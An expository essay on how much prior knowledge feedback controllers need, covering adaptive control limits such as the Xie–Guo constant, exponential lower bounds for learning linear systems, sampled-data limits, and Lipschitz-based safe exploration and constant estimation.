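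Fu and Barmish point out that the state can make a large excursion however close to zero it starts, because the search may have to pass through many bad settings before it reaches a good one. The theorem therefore does not guarantee Lyapunov stability, the property that the state stays as close to zero as one likes provided it starts close enough.

A real machine would probably not recover from such an excursion, either. A purely linear system follows the same law at 300,000 as at 1, and its controller can apply an action of any size. But if ẏ = y + u and a real motor can't deliver more than 1 in either direction, no controller can bring y back once it exceeds 1. So even the guarantee of eventual stability depends on the law holding at every scale, which is a strong piece of prior knowledge about any physical device.

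Noise causes a different failure in the sign-changing scheme, where z rises by the square of the measured output. A small persistent sensor error keeps the measured output from staying at zero, so z rises indefinitely and the gain repeatedly takes the wrong sign. Fu and Barmish simulated this with a = q = 1 and a starting state of 5, and a measurement error of 0.25 sin(100t) destabilised the system. They note that, in principle, an arbitrarily small error of this kind can destabilise it.

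How bad this is depends on the scheme. Helmke and Prätzel-Wolters studied small disturbances added to the system itself. They compared the rule ż = y with rules in which the internal variable rises with y² or another even power of y. Arbitrarily small sinusoidal disturbances caused bursts under the even-power rules, meaning that a seemingly settled output suddenly shot up again. There were no bursts under ż = y, and even a disturbance of 1000 cos(10t) had only a marginal effect. Their theorem for ż = y requires the accumulated disturbance to stay bounded, so pushes in one direction must cancel pushes in the other. A slight slope under the cart would break that condition because it always pushes the same way.

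### What two more assumptions buy

To eliminate the large excursions, Fu and Barmish reintroduce some prior knowledge. They assume that the system's order has a known upper limit and that, for each order, the set of possible systems is compact. Here, compact means that the unknown coefficients lie within finite ranges that include their endpoints.

These assumptions let the designer replace an endless search with a finite list of controller settings K₁, …, K_f, prepared in advance, at least one of which must work. Each possible system has some setting that stabilises it, and the same setting also stabilises all sufficiently similar systems. Because the set of possible systems is compact, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover it. In one of their examples, a second-order system with one unknown parameter, five settings are enough.

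The controller tries the first setting and watches the energy of the output over a sliding window. If the energy fails to fall as fast as it should, the controller moves to the next setting, and it never needs more than f − 1 switches. For every system in the set and every starting state x(0), the state then satisfies

‖x(t)‖² ≤ M e^(−λt) ‖x(0)‖²

where M and λ are positive constants that are the same for the whole set.

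This theorem is much more useful when the state must never exceed some size r. It is enough to start within r/√M of zero, and the designer can in principle calculate M in advance. The theorem guarantees safety, but it relies on the kind of knowledge that the earlier controllers did without.

In the one-variable system with a = 1 and q either 1 or −1, two settings suffice, u = 2y and u = −2y, with a waiting period of half a time unit. If the first setting is wrong, the output grows at rate 3 for half a time unit, by a factor of about 4.5, before the controller switches and the output decays. A further modification restarts the list of settings when it runs out. The controller then also tolerates the measurement error that destabilised the sign-changing scheme, and the state settles near zero, at a distance comparable to the error.

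Fu and Barmish admit that finding the list of settings may take a prohibitive amount of computation. In their proof, M is a product of f factors, each greater than 1, so a long list can make the guarantee very weak. The compactness condition also excludes some systems that engineers care about, including those with arbitrarily fast unmodelled dynamics. Finally, the ranges have to be justified, because if the true system lies outside them, there may be no setting on the list that works.

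### A newer controller "without prior knowledge"

Ho and Doyle (2020), in *Robust Model-Free Learning and Control without Prior Knowledge*, return to the more ambitious goal and handle disturbances as well. Their system is

next state = A·(state) + action + disturbance

where the matrix A is completely unknown and the disturbances are bounded by some unknown amount. The title promises a little too much. The controller measures the whole state, up to bounded noise, and has a separate actuator for each state variable, with a known effect. Ho and Doyle themselves call this a very restrictive class of linear systems. Three of the four classical assumptions concern things that this set-up settles in advance: the order, the relative degree and the sign of the gain.

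The controller never estimates A. It writes the current state as a weighted sum of past states, using the weights with the smallest total absolute value. Because the system is linear, applying the same weights to the past outcomes predicts the next state if the controller does nothing, with some error from past disturbances. The controller then chooses an action to cancel the predicted state. Before any real data arrive, it uses a few invented data points.

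With a single state variable and no disturbance, the system is the earlier one-line example, which starts at 0.5 and has limits of −1 and 1. Suppose a is 4, and the invented data say that a state of 0.1 with no action leads to 0. The controller's first action is then 0, and the state jumps to 2, which breaks the constraint. The controller now has one real observation, that 0.5 with no action leads to 2, and this is enough for it to stabilise the system. Because 2 is four times 0.5, it infers that with no action the state would next go to four times 2, or 8. It applies −8, and the next state is exactly 0.

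Ho and Doyle prove that the state stays bounded for every A and every bounded disturbance. They show that only finitely many steps can involve a large jump, because the data from each jump lets the controller handle similar states. But the bound depends on A and on the disturbances, so a designer who knows neither can't calculate it. It can also be enormous. For a single state variable with a = 2, disturbances of at most 1 and an invented data point at 1, their formulas give a bound of about 7.5 on the long-run size of the state and about 3,800 on its peak, from a start near zero. In three dimensions, with the same ratio of disturbances to initial data, the bound on the peak has more than 600 digits. These bounds are surely very loose, and Ho and Doyle report good performance in simulations on 1,000 random three-dimensional systems, but those results don't guarantee good performance on a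 particular machine.

### The unavoidable cost of learning a linear system

No deterministic controller can avoid large excursions on every linear system with many state variables. *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Chen and Hazan, 2020) proves this for the same kind of system with no disturbances, starting from a state of size 1. For every deterministic controller, there is a matrix A that never stretches any state by more than a factor of 2, but for which the state reaches a size of at least 2^(d−1) by step d, where d is the number of state variables. That is 512 for d = 10 and more than 500 million for d = 30.

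The proof imagines an opponent who fills in A while the controller acts:

- At each step the state has a component in a direction that the controller has not yet explored, so the opponent is still free to decide what A does to it.
- The opponent lets A double this component and turn it into another new direction, chosen after seeing the controller's action.
- He also picks the sign so that the action adds to the component instead of cancelling it.
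- The unexplored component therefore at least doubles at every step until the controller has run out of new directions.

Since the controller is deterministic, the opponent can work out all its actions beforehand and choose a single fixed matrix that does the same damage. Chen and Hazan prove a similar exponential lower bound, with a smaller exponent, for randomised controllers, which Guo's definition of feedback left out.

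All this happens even though a controller that knew A could bring the state to zero in one step, and even though every matrix the opponent might choose lies in a bounded set. A compactness condition like Fu and Barmish's can make the worst peak finite, but it doesn't make it small.

Chen and Hazan also give an algorithm whose start-up cost roughly matches their lower bound. It applies actions so large that their effects are much larger than any disturbance, and estimates the dynamics from the response. Then it computes a stabilising controller, which shrinks the state again. They call this black-box control because the algorithm starts without a stabilising controller. It still needs several numbers as inputs, including an upper limit on the size of the system's matrices and a measure of how easily the actions can steer the state, and it assumes disturbances of at most 1. When they wrote,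 it was an open problem whether an algorithm could do as well without exponentially large actions.

Later work has found classes of systems in which the growth is much smaller. Hu, Wierman and Qu (2022), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stabilizing LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory*, observe that a controller needn't learn the parts of a system that die away by themselves. Many large systems have only a few unstable modes, which are independent patterns of motion that grow if left alone. Their algorithm first lets the system run and learns only how these modes behave. It then acts only once every several steps, so the stable parts can fade in between. The state's growth is exponential in the number k of unstable modes, up to logarithmic factors, instead of in the total number n of state variables. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because every mode in the opponent's matrix is unstable,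 so k equals n.

The theorem of Hu and colleagues leaves out noise. Zhang, Nakahira and Qu (2024) include it in *Learning to Stabilize Unknown LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory under Stochastic Noise*, and prove that their method stabilises the system before the size of the state reaches 2^(O(k log n)), where n is the number of state variables, k is the number of unstable modes, and O(·) hides a constant factor. For a system with a hundred state variables and two unstable modes, that is a large improvement on 2^100. However, the bound still allows the state to grow this much before the controller stabilises it, and the hidden constant multiplies the exponent.

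Some of this growth seems to be inherent in how such methods learn. *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025) also concentrates on the unstable part. Its main bound on the number of time steps required grows only logarithmically with the dimension, but is inversely proportional to log|λ|, where |λ| is the factor by which the slowest-growing unstable mode grows per step. This amounts to waiting until that mode has grown by a certain factor. A mode that grows by 1 per cent per step takes about 70 steps to double, and estimation becomes infeasible as |λ| approaches 1. The method identifies an unstable mode by its growth, and the faster modes grow even more in the meantime.

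Learners that can restart the system avoid the exponential blow-up. Hu and colleagues mention methods that use many short runs and reset the state to zero after each, so that it never has time to become large. These methods require someone to be able to stop the system mid-run and reset it. Most other work on learning to control linear systems assumes a stabilising controller from the start. Hu and colleagues call this assumption "by no means practical", since finding such a controller is already a large part of the task.

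## How much uncertainty feedback can overcome

The controllers in the last section needed no numbers because their designers knew that the system was linear. Xie and Guo dropped the assumption of linearity and asked how large the uncertainty class can be before every possible feedback law fails on some system in it. For systems with a single output, they found that the limit is exactly 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91. Control theorists now call this number the Xie–Guo constant.

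### The theorem

The system is yₜ₊₁ = f(yₜ) + uₜ + wₜ₊₁, where f is unknown and the disturbances w stay below some limit that the designer need not know. To measure how uncertain f is, Xie and Guo use a looser version of the Lipschitz constant. They require only that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| + c

for some finite c. The function may therefore jump, and L limits only how steep it is over long distances. The generalised Lipschitz constant of f is the lowest L for which this works (strictly, an infimum). Any bounded function has a generalised constant of zero, however jagged it is.

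Suppose the designer knows only that this constant is at most L. If L is below 3/2 + √2, a single feedback law keeps the output bounded for every such f, every bounded disturbance and every starting value. If L is 3/2 + √2 or more, then for every feedback law and every starting value, some f in the class makes the output unbounded.

When L is below 1, no controller is needed, because large outputs shrink on their own. Feedback makes control possible for L between 1 and 2.91.

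### Where 2.91 comes from

The nearest-neighbour controller from the first section achieves this by cancelling its estimate of f and steering the output towards the midpoint of all outputs so far. Xie and Guo explain that the estimate is more reliable when the nearest past output is closer, so the next output should land near old ones, and the midpoint is the most cautious target.

Let R be the width of the range of outputs so far, and suppose that the latest output landed a distance d outside the old range. The nearest past output is at the old edge, so the estimate of f is wrong by at most Ld, leaving disturbances and jumps aside. The next output then lies within Ld of the midpoint. The edge of the range is R/2 from the midpoint, so the next output can land outside the range by at most

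Ld − R/2.

Each excursion widens the range, and a wider range leaves less room for the next excursion. Whether the excursions stop depends on L. Li and Shi (2017), in *Feedback Capacity over Networks*, set out this step clearly. If Rₘ is the width after m excursions, then

Rₘ₊₁ ≤ (L + ½)Rₘ − L·Rₘ₋₁.

For the width to grow for ever by a factor λ each time, λ must solve λ² − (L + ½)λ + L = 0. This equation has no real solution when (L + ½)² is less than 4L, which is the case for L between 3/2 − √2 and 3/2 + √2. The solutions of the recursion then oscillate. But the range of past outputs can't shrink, so it can't follow an oscillating solution, and the growth has to stop. (Below 3/2 − √2, about 0.09, the solutions simply die out.)

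As a numerical example, suppose the first two outputs are one unit apart and every excursion is as large as the inequality allows.

| L | Successive excursions | Final width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5, 1.75, 1.375, then none | 5.6 |
| 2.9 | growing for about 50 excursions | almost a trillion |
| 3 | 2.5, 5.75, 12.6, and so on | no limit |

The system in the middle row is below the constant, so it counts as stabilised under the theorem, although a cart that started with a gap of one millimetre could travel almost a million kilometres. Performance can be good once the output has settled. Xie and Guo show that the long-run error in following a target depends on the jumps in f and on the disturbances, not on how large the early excursions were.

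### How an opponent defeats every controller

For L at or above the constant, the proof again uses an imaginary opponent who fills in f while the controller acts. When an output lands a distance d outside the old range, the opponent can, under the slope limit, choose any value of f there within Ld of its value at the nearest past output. This gives an interval of possible next outputs, which the controller can shift but not narrow. The controller does best by centring the interval on the midpoint of the range. The opponent then picks one end, and the next output lands at least Ld − R/2 outside the range.

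The same expression as before is now a lower limit on the excursion. The equation for λ now has real solutions greater than 1, so the opponent can keep the excursions growing for ever. Joining the chosen values with straight lines gives a single function whose slope never exceeds L.

Xie and Guo deliberately assumed that the controller's action has a known effect, applies directly to the output and can be of any size, so the limit is due to uncertainty alone. The impossibility half of their result also holds for any wider class of systems that includes this one.

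If the designer also knows one qualitative fact about the shape of f, that it is symmetric, the critical slope rises from 2.91 to 4. Observing f at x then also gives its value at −x, and the controller can aim for zero. The largest distance from zero, B, now satisfies Bₘ₊₁ ≤ L(Bₘ − Bₘ₋₁), apart from a constant. The new limit is 4 because the corresponding equation, λ² − Lλ + L = 0, has real solutions only when L ≥ 4.

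Xie and Guo are not very concerned about how a designer would find a value for L. They say that most practical systems are "not really" black boxes and that checking the slope condition doesn't require knowing the whole function. Their example is a bounded function, which meets the condition automatically, but they admit that stability was never in doubt for such a function. For an unbounded function, the designer still has to find a slope bound, and estimating one from data has its own difficulties.

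Connecting systems lowers the limit. Li and Shi study networks in which every node has the same unknown f and nodes influence each other with known weights. The critical slope becomes (3/2 + √2) divided by the largest total weight (in absolute value) acting on any one node. If that total is 2, the limit is about 1.46. This limit applies to a guarantee covering all networks with that total, and a particular network may tolerate a steeper slope. They leave open the simple case of two identical machines that don't affect each other but share their data. Each machine's data may provide information about f that helps control the other, so the pair might tolerate a steeper slope than either could alone.

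### One unknown number in a fast-growing law

The slope condition rules out functions that grow faster than a straight line. One might expect such functions to be manageable if the designer knows nearly everything else about them. Guo reviews the case

yₜ₊₁ = θf(yₜ) + uₜ + wₜ₊₁,

where f is known and grows like the b-th power of y, and the only unknown is the number θ. Both θ and the noise are Gaussian. If b is below 4, a controller that estimates θ by least squares and cancels the estimated term stabilises the system, and its total squared error beyond the unavoidable noise grows only like the logarithm of time. If b is 4 or more, then under every feedback law the output has a positive probability of going to infinity, faster than exponentially.

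Guo calls the number 4 somewhat surprising, since nothing in the set-up points to it. A rough calculation shows where it comes from. The noise has a size of about 1, so an observation made at output y gives θ with an error of about 1/|y|ᵇ. At the next output the controller multiplies this error by the new value of f. Hence |yₜ₊₁| is roughly |yₜ|ᵇ/|yₜ₋₁|ᵇ. Taking logarithms, with aₜ = log|yₜ|, gives

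aₜ₊₁ = b(aₜ − aₜ₋₁),

the same recursion as in the symmetric case, with b in place of L. It can grow without oscillating only if b is at least 4.

The limit on b exists only because of noise. If there were no noise, one informative observation would determine θ exactly and the problem would be trivial for any b. When noise is present, the estimates of θ can converge to the true value while the output still explodes, because f amplifies the remaining error faster than the error shrinks. The result doesn't depend on the occasional very large shocks that Gaussian noise allows. Li and Xie prove in *On Robust Stability of Discrete-Time Adaptive Nonlinear Control* that a growth rate below 4 is also the exact condition when the noise is bounded and the controller must cope with the worst case.

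Additional unknown numbers make matters worse. Take

yₜ₊₁ = θ₁yₜ³ + θ₂yₜ² + uₜ + wₜ₊₁.

With the cubic term alone, the growth rate is 3 and feedback can stabilise the system. With both terms, Guo's condition is that no feedback law can stabilise the system if the polynomial z³ − 3z² + z + 2 is negative anywhere between 1 and 3, and it is about −0.09 at z = 1.8. So adding a second unknown coefficient makes the system impossible to stabilise, even though its term grows more slowly than the first. In general, the same happens for any leading power above 1 if there are enough unknown coefficients. Guo gives this as the reason for studying functions that grow at most linearly when f has no known form.

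### Sampling too slowly

Real systems change continuously, but a digital controller measures them at intervals and holds its action fixed in between. The relevant uncertainty is therefore the slope of the system per unit of time multiplied by the length of the interval.

The system is ẋ = f(x) + u, where f is unknown except that |f(x)| ≤ L|x| + c, and L is now a rate per second. The controller samples every h seconds. Guo reports two limits that he and Feng Xue established. If Lh is below log 4, about 1.39, some feedback law stabilises every system in the class. If Lh is above 7.53, no law does, and the opponent can make the state grow by a factor of at least Lh/2 at every sample.

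With a slope of 100 per second, the first limit gives a sampling interval of about 14 milliseconds and the second about 75. Stabilisation is guaranteed to be possible at intervals below the first limit and impossible, at least for the class as a whole, at intervals above the second. Neither theorem covers the intervals in between, and Guo listed closing this gap as an open problem.

The gap has since narrowed from above. Ren and Guo (2005), in *An impossibility theorem on sampled-data feedback of uncertain nonlinear systems*, lowered 7.53 to about 4.757, which reduces 75 milliseconds to 48. Ren, Cheng and Guo (2014), in *Further Results on Limitations of Sampled-Data Feedback*, obtain the same constant as a special case of a more general theorem. For the lower end, they still cite log 4. Another result had by then extended that bound to systems with an unknown parameter in the action's effect,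 but had not improved the number. Intervals from 14 to 48 milliseconds therefore remain undecided.

In the proof by Ren and colleagues, the opponent has two candidate functions for f at each sample, which the controller cannot tell apart because they would have produced exactly the same measurements. One pushes the state outwards as hard as the class allows at the present state, and the other barely pushes at all. When the state is positive and the controller pushes back only moderately, the opponent picks the first function, and the state moves further out. If the controller pushes back hard enough to overcome the first function, the opponent picks the second, and the state crosses zero and ends up further away on the negative side, where f again pushes outwards. In both cases the next measured state is larger in size by at least a fixed factor, and the opponent has a new pair of candidates.

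Sampling faster doesn't always help. Ren and colleagues mention a result of Xue and Guo for systems with continuous random disturbances and dynamics that grow faster than linearly. No sampled controller can stabilise these systems globally, even when f is known and sampling is fast.

### Many dimensions

Most machines have more than one state variable, and the exact limit for them was long unknown. An early paper, *A limit to the capability of feedback* (2002), treats systems whose next output depends on the last p outputs. It gives an inequality involving p and the Lipschitz constant L under which no feedback law works. For p = 2, the inequality as Guo states it rules out stabilisation once L reaches about 1.8. Whether feedback succeeds below that level remained open.

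In the preprint *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, Liu (2026) studies the direct generalisation of Xie and Guo's problem in which the state, action and disturbance each have d components and f may mix the components in any way. Liu proves that for every d there is a critical slope Γ_d below which one feedback law stabilises the whole class. At or above Γ_d, for every feedback law and starting state, the class contains a continuous f that the law fails to stabilise, even without disturbances.

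For d = 1, the critical slope is the Xie–Guo constant, about 2.91. The critical slope never rises as d increases, so this value is an upper bound in every dimension. For d = 2, Liu shows only that the slope lies between 1.4 and 2.91. For large d, it is close to 1 + (log d)/(2d), and explicit bounds put it below 1.141 for d = 100 and below 1.01975 for d = 1,000.

A system with a slope below 1 stays bounded with no controller at all. The best possible learning controller that knows only a slope bound nearly triples this limit in one dimension, but raises it by less than 2 per cent with a thousand state variables. In one dimension, an excursion can go only up or down, and old observations soon lie on both sides. With a thousand, there is nearly always a direction in which every past observation is far away. Linear systems of the same size can be stabilised at much higher slopes, though with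 very large excursions, so knowing that a system is linear helps a great deal.

Liu's proof turns the problem into a game. After each step the controller can subtract its own action from the new state, which leaves the "response" rₜ = f(xₜ) + wₜ₊₁. In the game there is no f. The controller picks an action, an opponent picks a response, and the new state is their sum. The opponent has to keep his responses consistent with some slope-limited function, which means that for some finite B

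‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖ ≤ ℓ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ + B

for all pairs of steps i and j. He wins if he manages this and also drives the state to unbounded distances. Otherwise the controller wins.

The argument then has four parts:

- A deep theorem of set theory, Martin's theorem on Borel games, implies that one of the two players has a winning strategy at each slope ℓ.
- The same player wins from every opening position, because finitely many early moves can change B only by a finite amount.
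- A higher slope gives the opponent more freedom, so if he wins at one slope he wins at all higher ones. The critical slope Γ_d is where the winner changes.
- When the opponent wins at a slope ℓ, there is a real function with a slope only slightly above ℓ, together with bounded disturbances, that produces exactly his responses. So a win in the game is a genuine system that defeats the controller.

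Martin's theorem proves that a strategy exists but doesn't show how to program it. Liu combines such strategies, still without constructing them, into a single law for all slopes below Γ_d. The law starts with a low slope and a small allowance B, and moves to higher values whenever the observed responses violate them.

The preprint also gives an explicit nearest-neighbour controller. It cancels the response observed at the closest past state and aims for the starting state instead of a midpoint. Like the one-dimensional version, it doesn't need a slope bound or disturbance bound as an input; only the proof uses these assumptions. Liu proves that this rule is stable for slopes below 2 in one dimension and below 1.4 in two. His formula gives limits of about 1.16 in three dimensions and 1.0007 in ten, so in ten dimensions the proof covers hardly any system that needs a controller. The rule may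 work for much larger slopes, since these are limits of the proof and not necessarily of the rule.

Even where the proof applies, an engineer can't tell how far the state will travel, because the bound depends on the starting state, the true system and the size of the disturbances. Liu's work is a single-author preprint with a long proof, so it warrants some caution, although its one-dimensional case agrees with the established theorem.

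### From a bounded state to a safe one

A controller that must stay within fixed limits needs far more than a slope below a critical value. Schiffer and Janson examine how much more for a noisy one-dimensional system whose next state is a·x + b·u + w, with a and b unknown. To be safe, the controller must keep the expected next state, a·x + b·u, between two limits at every step, which leaves a margin for the noise w. It must meet this condition with high probability over the whole run.

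Besides the known intervals for a and b, they assume a known starting controller that keeps the expected next state within the limits, with a small margin, from every state the noise could plausibly produce.

If the intervals are too wide, no controller is safe for every system they allow. Suppose the limits are −1 and 1, noise has carried the state to 1.5, a lies between 0.8 and 1.6, and b lies between 1 and 1.5. To stay below the upper limit when a = 1.6 and b = 1, the controller needs 2.4 + u ≤ 1, so u can be at most −1.4. To stay above the lower limit when a = 0.8 and b = 1.5, it needs 1.2 + 1.5u ≥ −1, so u must be at least −1.47. This leaves a narrow band of safe actions. If b could be as high as 2, the second condition would require u to be at least −1.1, and no action would satisfy both.

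In the earlier example, with a between 100 and 101 and b known to be exactly 1, the controller could safely choose any action from −51 to −49.5 at x = 0.5. If b may be anywhere from 1 to 1.1, no action is safe. Guaranteeing that the state stays below 1 takes an action of −49.5 or lower, but if the motor is 10 per cent stronger than nominal, any action below about −46.4 can send the state past −1. The designer would have to know the motor's strength to within about 3 per cent. A very unstable system needs large actions to cancel its motion, so even a small percentage error in the motor's strength can push the state outside its limits.

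In the first example, an engineer who has checked the intervals has established that safe learning is possible and has also found a safe action for the state 1.5. She can do the same for every state closer to zero. A list of those actions is a safe controller, so assuming a known controller adds less than it seems to. Schiffer and Janson say that, apart from the small margin, this assumption amounts to being able to identify any safe controller at all, and that without one safe learning is "clearly impossible".

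The two conditions are not quite the same. Suppose the intervals leave no safe action at 1.5, but the system starts at zero and the noise is small. An adaptive controller might learn a and b well enough near zero before the state reaches 1.5. The task would then be feasible even though no fixed rule available at the start would be safe everywhere. Schiffer and Janson describe their assumptions as only slightly stronger than feasibility, and say that, to their knowledge, nobody has quantified exactly how much prior information safe learning needs. This problem has no counterpart to the Xie–Guo constant, and the examples suggest that a single number would be hard to find, because the answer depends on the intervals, the limits and the noise together.

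The known controller can be a poor one that uses far too much force or keeps the state needlessly far from the limits. The algorithm first runs it with small random variations, estimates a and b from the results, and switches to better controllers as the estimates improve. Over T steps the extra loss, compared with the best controller in a chosen class that knows a and b, grows like T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. For a million steps that is on the order of 10,000, compared with 1,000 if it grew like √T.

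When the noise is strong enough to occasionally push the state from one limit to the other, they achieve the better rate because of the safety limits themselves. If a controller always applies u = −Kx, then u stays proportional to x and the data determine only a − bK, not a and b separately. Near a limit, a safe controller has to depart from that proportion. Each departure gives information about a and b separately, so the controller explores without deviating more than safety already requires.

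## Assuming smoothness

A controller that certifies its actions in advance needs a number for the slope limit, whereas the feedback laws of Xie, Guo and Liu do not. This number is usually a Lipschitz constant L, which limits what could happen at inputs the controller has never tried.

Suppose a robot can measure a safety value that must stay at or above 0, and each measurement is wrong by at most 0.1. It measures 1.0 at its current position, so the true value there is at least 0.9. If L = 2, the value can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so this single measurement is enough to show that every position within 0.9/2 = 0.45 units is safe. But if the true constant is 4, the value 0.45 units away may be as low as 0.9 − 4 × 0.45 = −0.9. The calculation would not reveal this error, because the measurement is still accurate to within 0.1.

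### Bounds from many measurements

With measurements y₁, …, yₙ at inputs x₁, …, xₙ and errors of at most ε, the unknown value at any input x lies between two limits:

lower(x) = the largest of yᵢ − ε − L|x − xᵢ| over all i

upper(x) = the smallest of yᵢ + ε + L|x − xᵢ| over all i

Milanese and Novara derived these bounds in 2004 for set membership identification, a method that keeps every function consistent with the data and the assumptions. These functions form the uncertainty class Fₖ, here restricted to functions with a slope limit. *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning* (Huang, 2023) restates their two main results, that the bounds are the tightest the data, L and ε allow, and that the midpoint between them is the prediction with the smallest worst-case error.

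In the robot's case, a second measurement of 1.0 taken 0.9 units away certifies the whole stretch in between. The bounds also partly test the assumptions. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound anywhere, no function with that L and ε could have produced the data, so at least one of the two numbers is too small. *Control of nonlinear systems* (2014) uses a similar test to find the smallest L compatible with the data for a given noise bound, though the true constant can be larger.

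### How the safe region grows and where it stops

The robot can move to the edge of the certified region, measure again and extend the region. Suppose the true safety value is 1 − x, so that positions beyond x = 1 are unsafe, and the robot starts at 0. Its measurements are exact, but the controller still has to allow for an error of 0.1. With L = 2 the robot can go to 0.45, then 0.675, then about 0.79, getting closer to 0.9 without passing it. With L = 4 it approaches the same point but needs more measurements.

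The size of L matters more if the robot can only move in steps of 0.1. It stops at 0.8 with L = 2 and at 0.6 with L = 4. With L = 10 it never leaves the start, because certifying one step requires a safety value of at least 1.0, and the controller can only guarantee 0.9.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, use this rule for an agent on a grid. A new state qualifies if, for some state already certified, the lower bound there minus L times the distance between the two states is at or above the threshold. They also require the agent to be able to reach the new state from the old region and return through certified states. Otherwise, a rover could move onto a ledge that is safe to stand on but that it cannot climb down from.

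Murali and colleagues assume that the agent knows where each action leads. When it doesn't, the slope limit has to apply to the dynamics. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, use one constant for changes of state, Lₛ, and another for changes of action, Lₐ. If an earlier action a′ in state s′ led to s″, then action a in state s must lead to somewhere within

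Lₛ · distance(s, s′) + Lₐ · distance(a, a′)

of s″. Every recorded transition gives a ball of this kind, and the outcome lies where all the balls overlap. A state joins the safe set if it has some action whose possible outcomes all lie in the set already. The set keeps growing in this way until no further state qualifies, and then the agent needs a new observation. For a quadrotor, the starting set might consist of hovering states, and a state counts as safe if the quadrotor can certainly get back from it to a hover.

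In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) show that this process ends at an equilibrium, where the region is the largest that the current model can certify and the model is the best that data from inside the region can provide. This region may be smaller than the largest truly safe one. They prove that the region can grow only if data from inside it rule out some outcomes outside it, and they conclude that some form of continuity is necessary. But other kinds of structure can also allow such inferences, such as the known linear form of the earlier one-line system.

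### The cost of too large a constant

An L that is too large keeps the guarantee valid but can make it useless. Yang and colleagues tested this on a system much like the cart without friction, with whole numbers for position, velocity and action. Its true constant is about 1.73. The learner started with exact knowledge of the dynamics near the resting point. Elsewhere it had a list of possible outcomes for each action, consisting of everything within two units of the true one. (This is a generous starting point, since an engineer has no way to centre such a list on the truth.)

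| L used by the learner | Share of the truly safe state–action pairs it certified |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 0.84% |

An overestimate of 16 per cent thus removed almost everything the learner could certify. The drop is sudden partly because of the grid. Neighbouring state–action pairs are 1 apart, so the learner can rule out an outcome 2 units from a neighbour's known outcome when L = 1.90 but not when L = 2.00. A finer grid would probably move or soften the drop. But in the paper's simulated pendulum, the certified share also falls sharply, from 52 to 9 per cent, when L rises from 3 to 4.

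Yang and colleagues advise starting with an overestimate of L and lowering it until the learner gets a reasonable result, without going below the true value. An engineer who doesn't know the true value can't tell when to stop. The engineer will also be most tempted to lower L further when the certified region is too small to be useful, which can happen even when L is already correct.

Overestimating L harms predictions less than it harms guarantees. As L grows, the upper and lower bounds move apart, but their midpoint approaches the measurement at the nearest input, as *NSM Converges to a k-NN Regressor Under Loose Lipschitz Estimates* (2020) reports. Guo's controller relies on the same nearest-neighbour estimate.

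### Deriving the constant from physics

The best source for L is a physical law with a range for its parameters. For a pendulum with its mass concentrated at the end of a light rod of length l, gravity gives an angular acceleration of

−(g/l) sin θ

where θ is the angle from the vertical. Its rate of change with θ is −(g/l) cos θ, which is never larger in size than g/l. If the engineer knows only that the length is between 0.4 and 0.6 metres, the worst case is the shortest pendulum, and L = 9.8/0.4 = 24.5 per second squared. This takes a tape measure and no experiments.

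The right formula depends on the object. For a uniform rod swinging from one end, the limit is 3g/2l, or 36.75 for the same range of lengths. An engineer who used the first formula instead would get a constant a third too low.

The number also depends on the units, so a constant copied from another project is meaningless without them. Yang and colleagues use a pendulum that is a uniform rod one metre long, observed every 0.3 seconds. A change of one radian in its angle changes its velocity at the next observation by up to 4.41 radians per second. They measure angles in steps of 0.05 radians and velocities in steps of 0.2 radians per second, and in those units the same slope is about 1.1.

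A rough model can make the constant much smaller. Suppose the engineer subtracts the prediction for a length of 0.5 metres and applies the smoothness assumption only to the remainder. The remainder's slope is at most 24.5 − 19.6 = 4.9, so the engineer can certify a region five times as wide from each measurement. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) does this with a learned model, using a constant for the difference between the model and the true system.

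Some physical laws have no single constant. Air drag grows roughly with the square of speed, so its slope keeps rising as the vehicle goes faster. An engineer can calculate L for speeds up to some limit, but the guarantee then holds only if the controller keeps the vehicle below that limit. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* involves the same trade-off, since a larger trusted region makes planning easier but tends to raise the constant. When the formulas are known but too complicated to differentiate by hand, *Nonlinear Dynamic Systems Parameterization Using Interval-Based Global Optimization* (2020) provides a method for computing the constant over a whole range of inputs. It stresses the need for a tight value, because the equations for designing an observer, which estimates the state from measurements, can have fewer solutions when the constant is too large.

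### Estimating the constant from data

Without a formula, the obvious way to estimate the constant is to divide the difference in value by the distance between the inputs for many pairs of measurements, and keep the largest slope. With exact measurements, this gives a lower bound on the true constant, because an unmeasured pair may have a steeper slope. Huang describes a classical estimator, due to Strongin, that multiplies the largest slope by a chosen factor, but the data do not determine how big that factor should be.

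Noise can instead make the estimate too high. If a function is completely flat and two measurements 0.01 apart have errors of +0.1 and −0.1, the apparent slope is 20. Subtracting twice the noise bound from each difference in measured values, before dividing by the distance between the points, corrects for this. *Identification of nonlinear controllers from data* (2013) proves that the corrected slope never exceeds the true constant. It is therefore a reliable lower bound on that constant, but safety requires an upper bound.

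*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains that nobody can estimate an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant without sampling every input, because the constant is a maximum over the entire input space. The paper instead constructs a lower confidence bound, and suggests setting its confidence level low enough that the bound will often exceed the true constant. That may give a sensible working value, but a controller needs an upper bound that holds more reliably.

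A more refined method comes from Wood and Zhang (1996), in *Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function*. As Yang and colleagues describe it:

1. Draw a batch of n pairs from the data and record the largest slope.
2. Repeat this m times to get m maximum slopes.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve with a definite upper end, to these maxima.
4. Take the fitted upper end as the Lipschitz constant.

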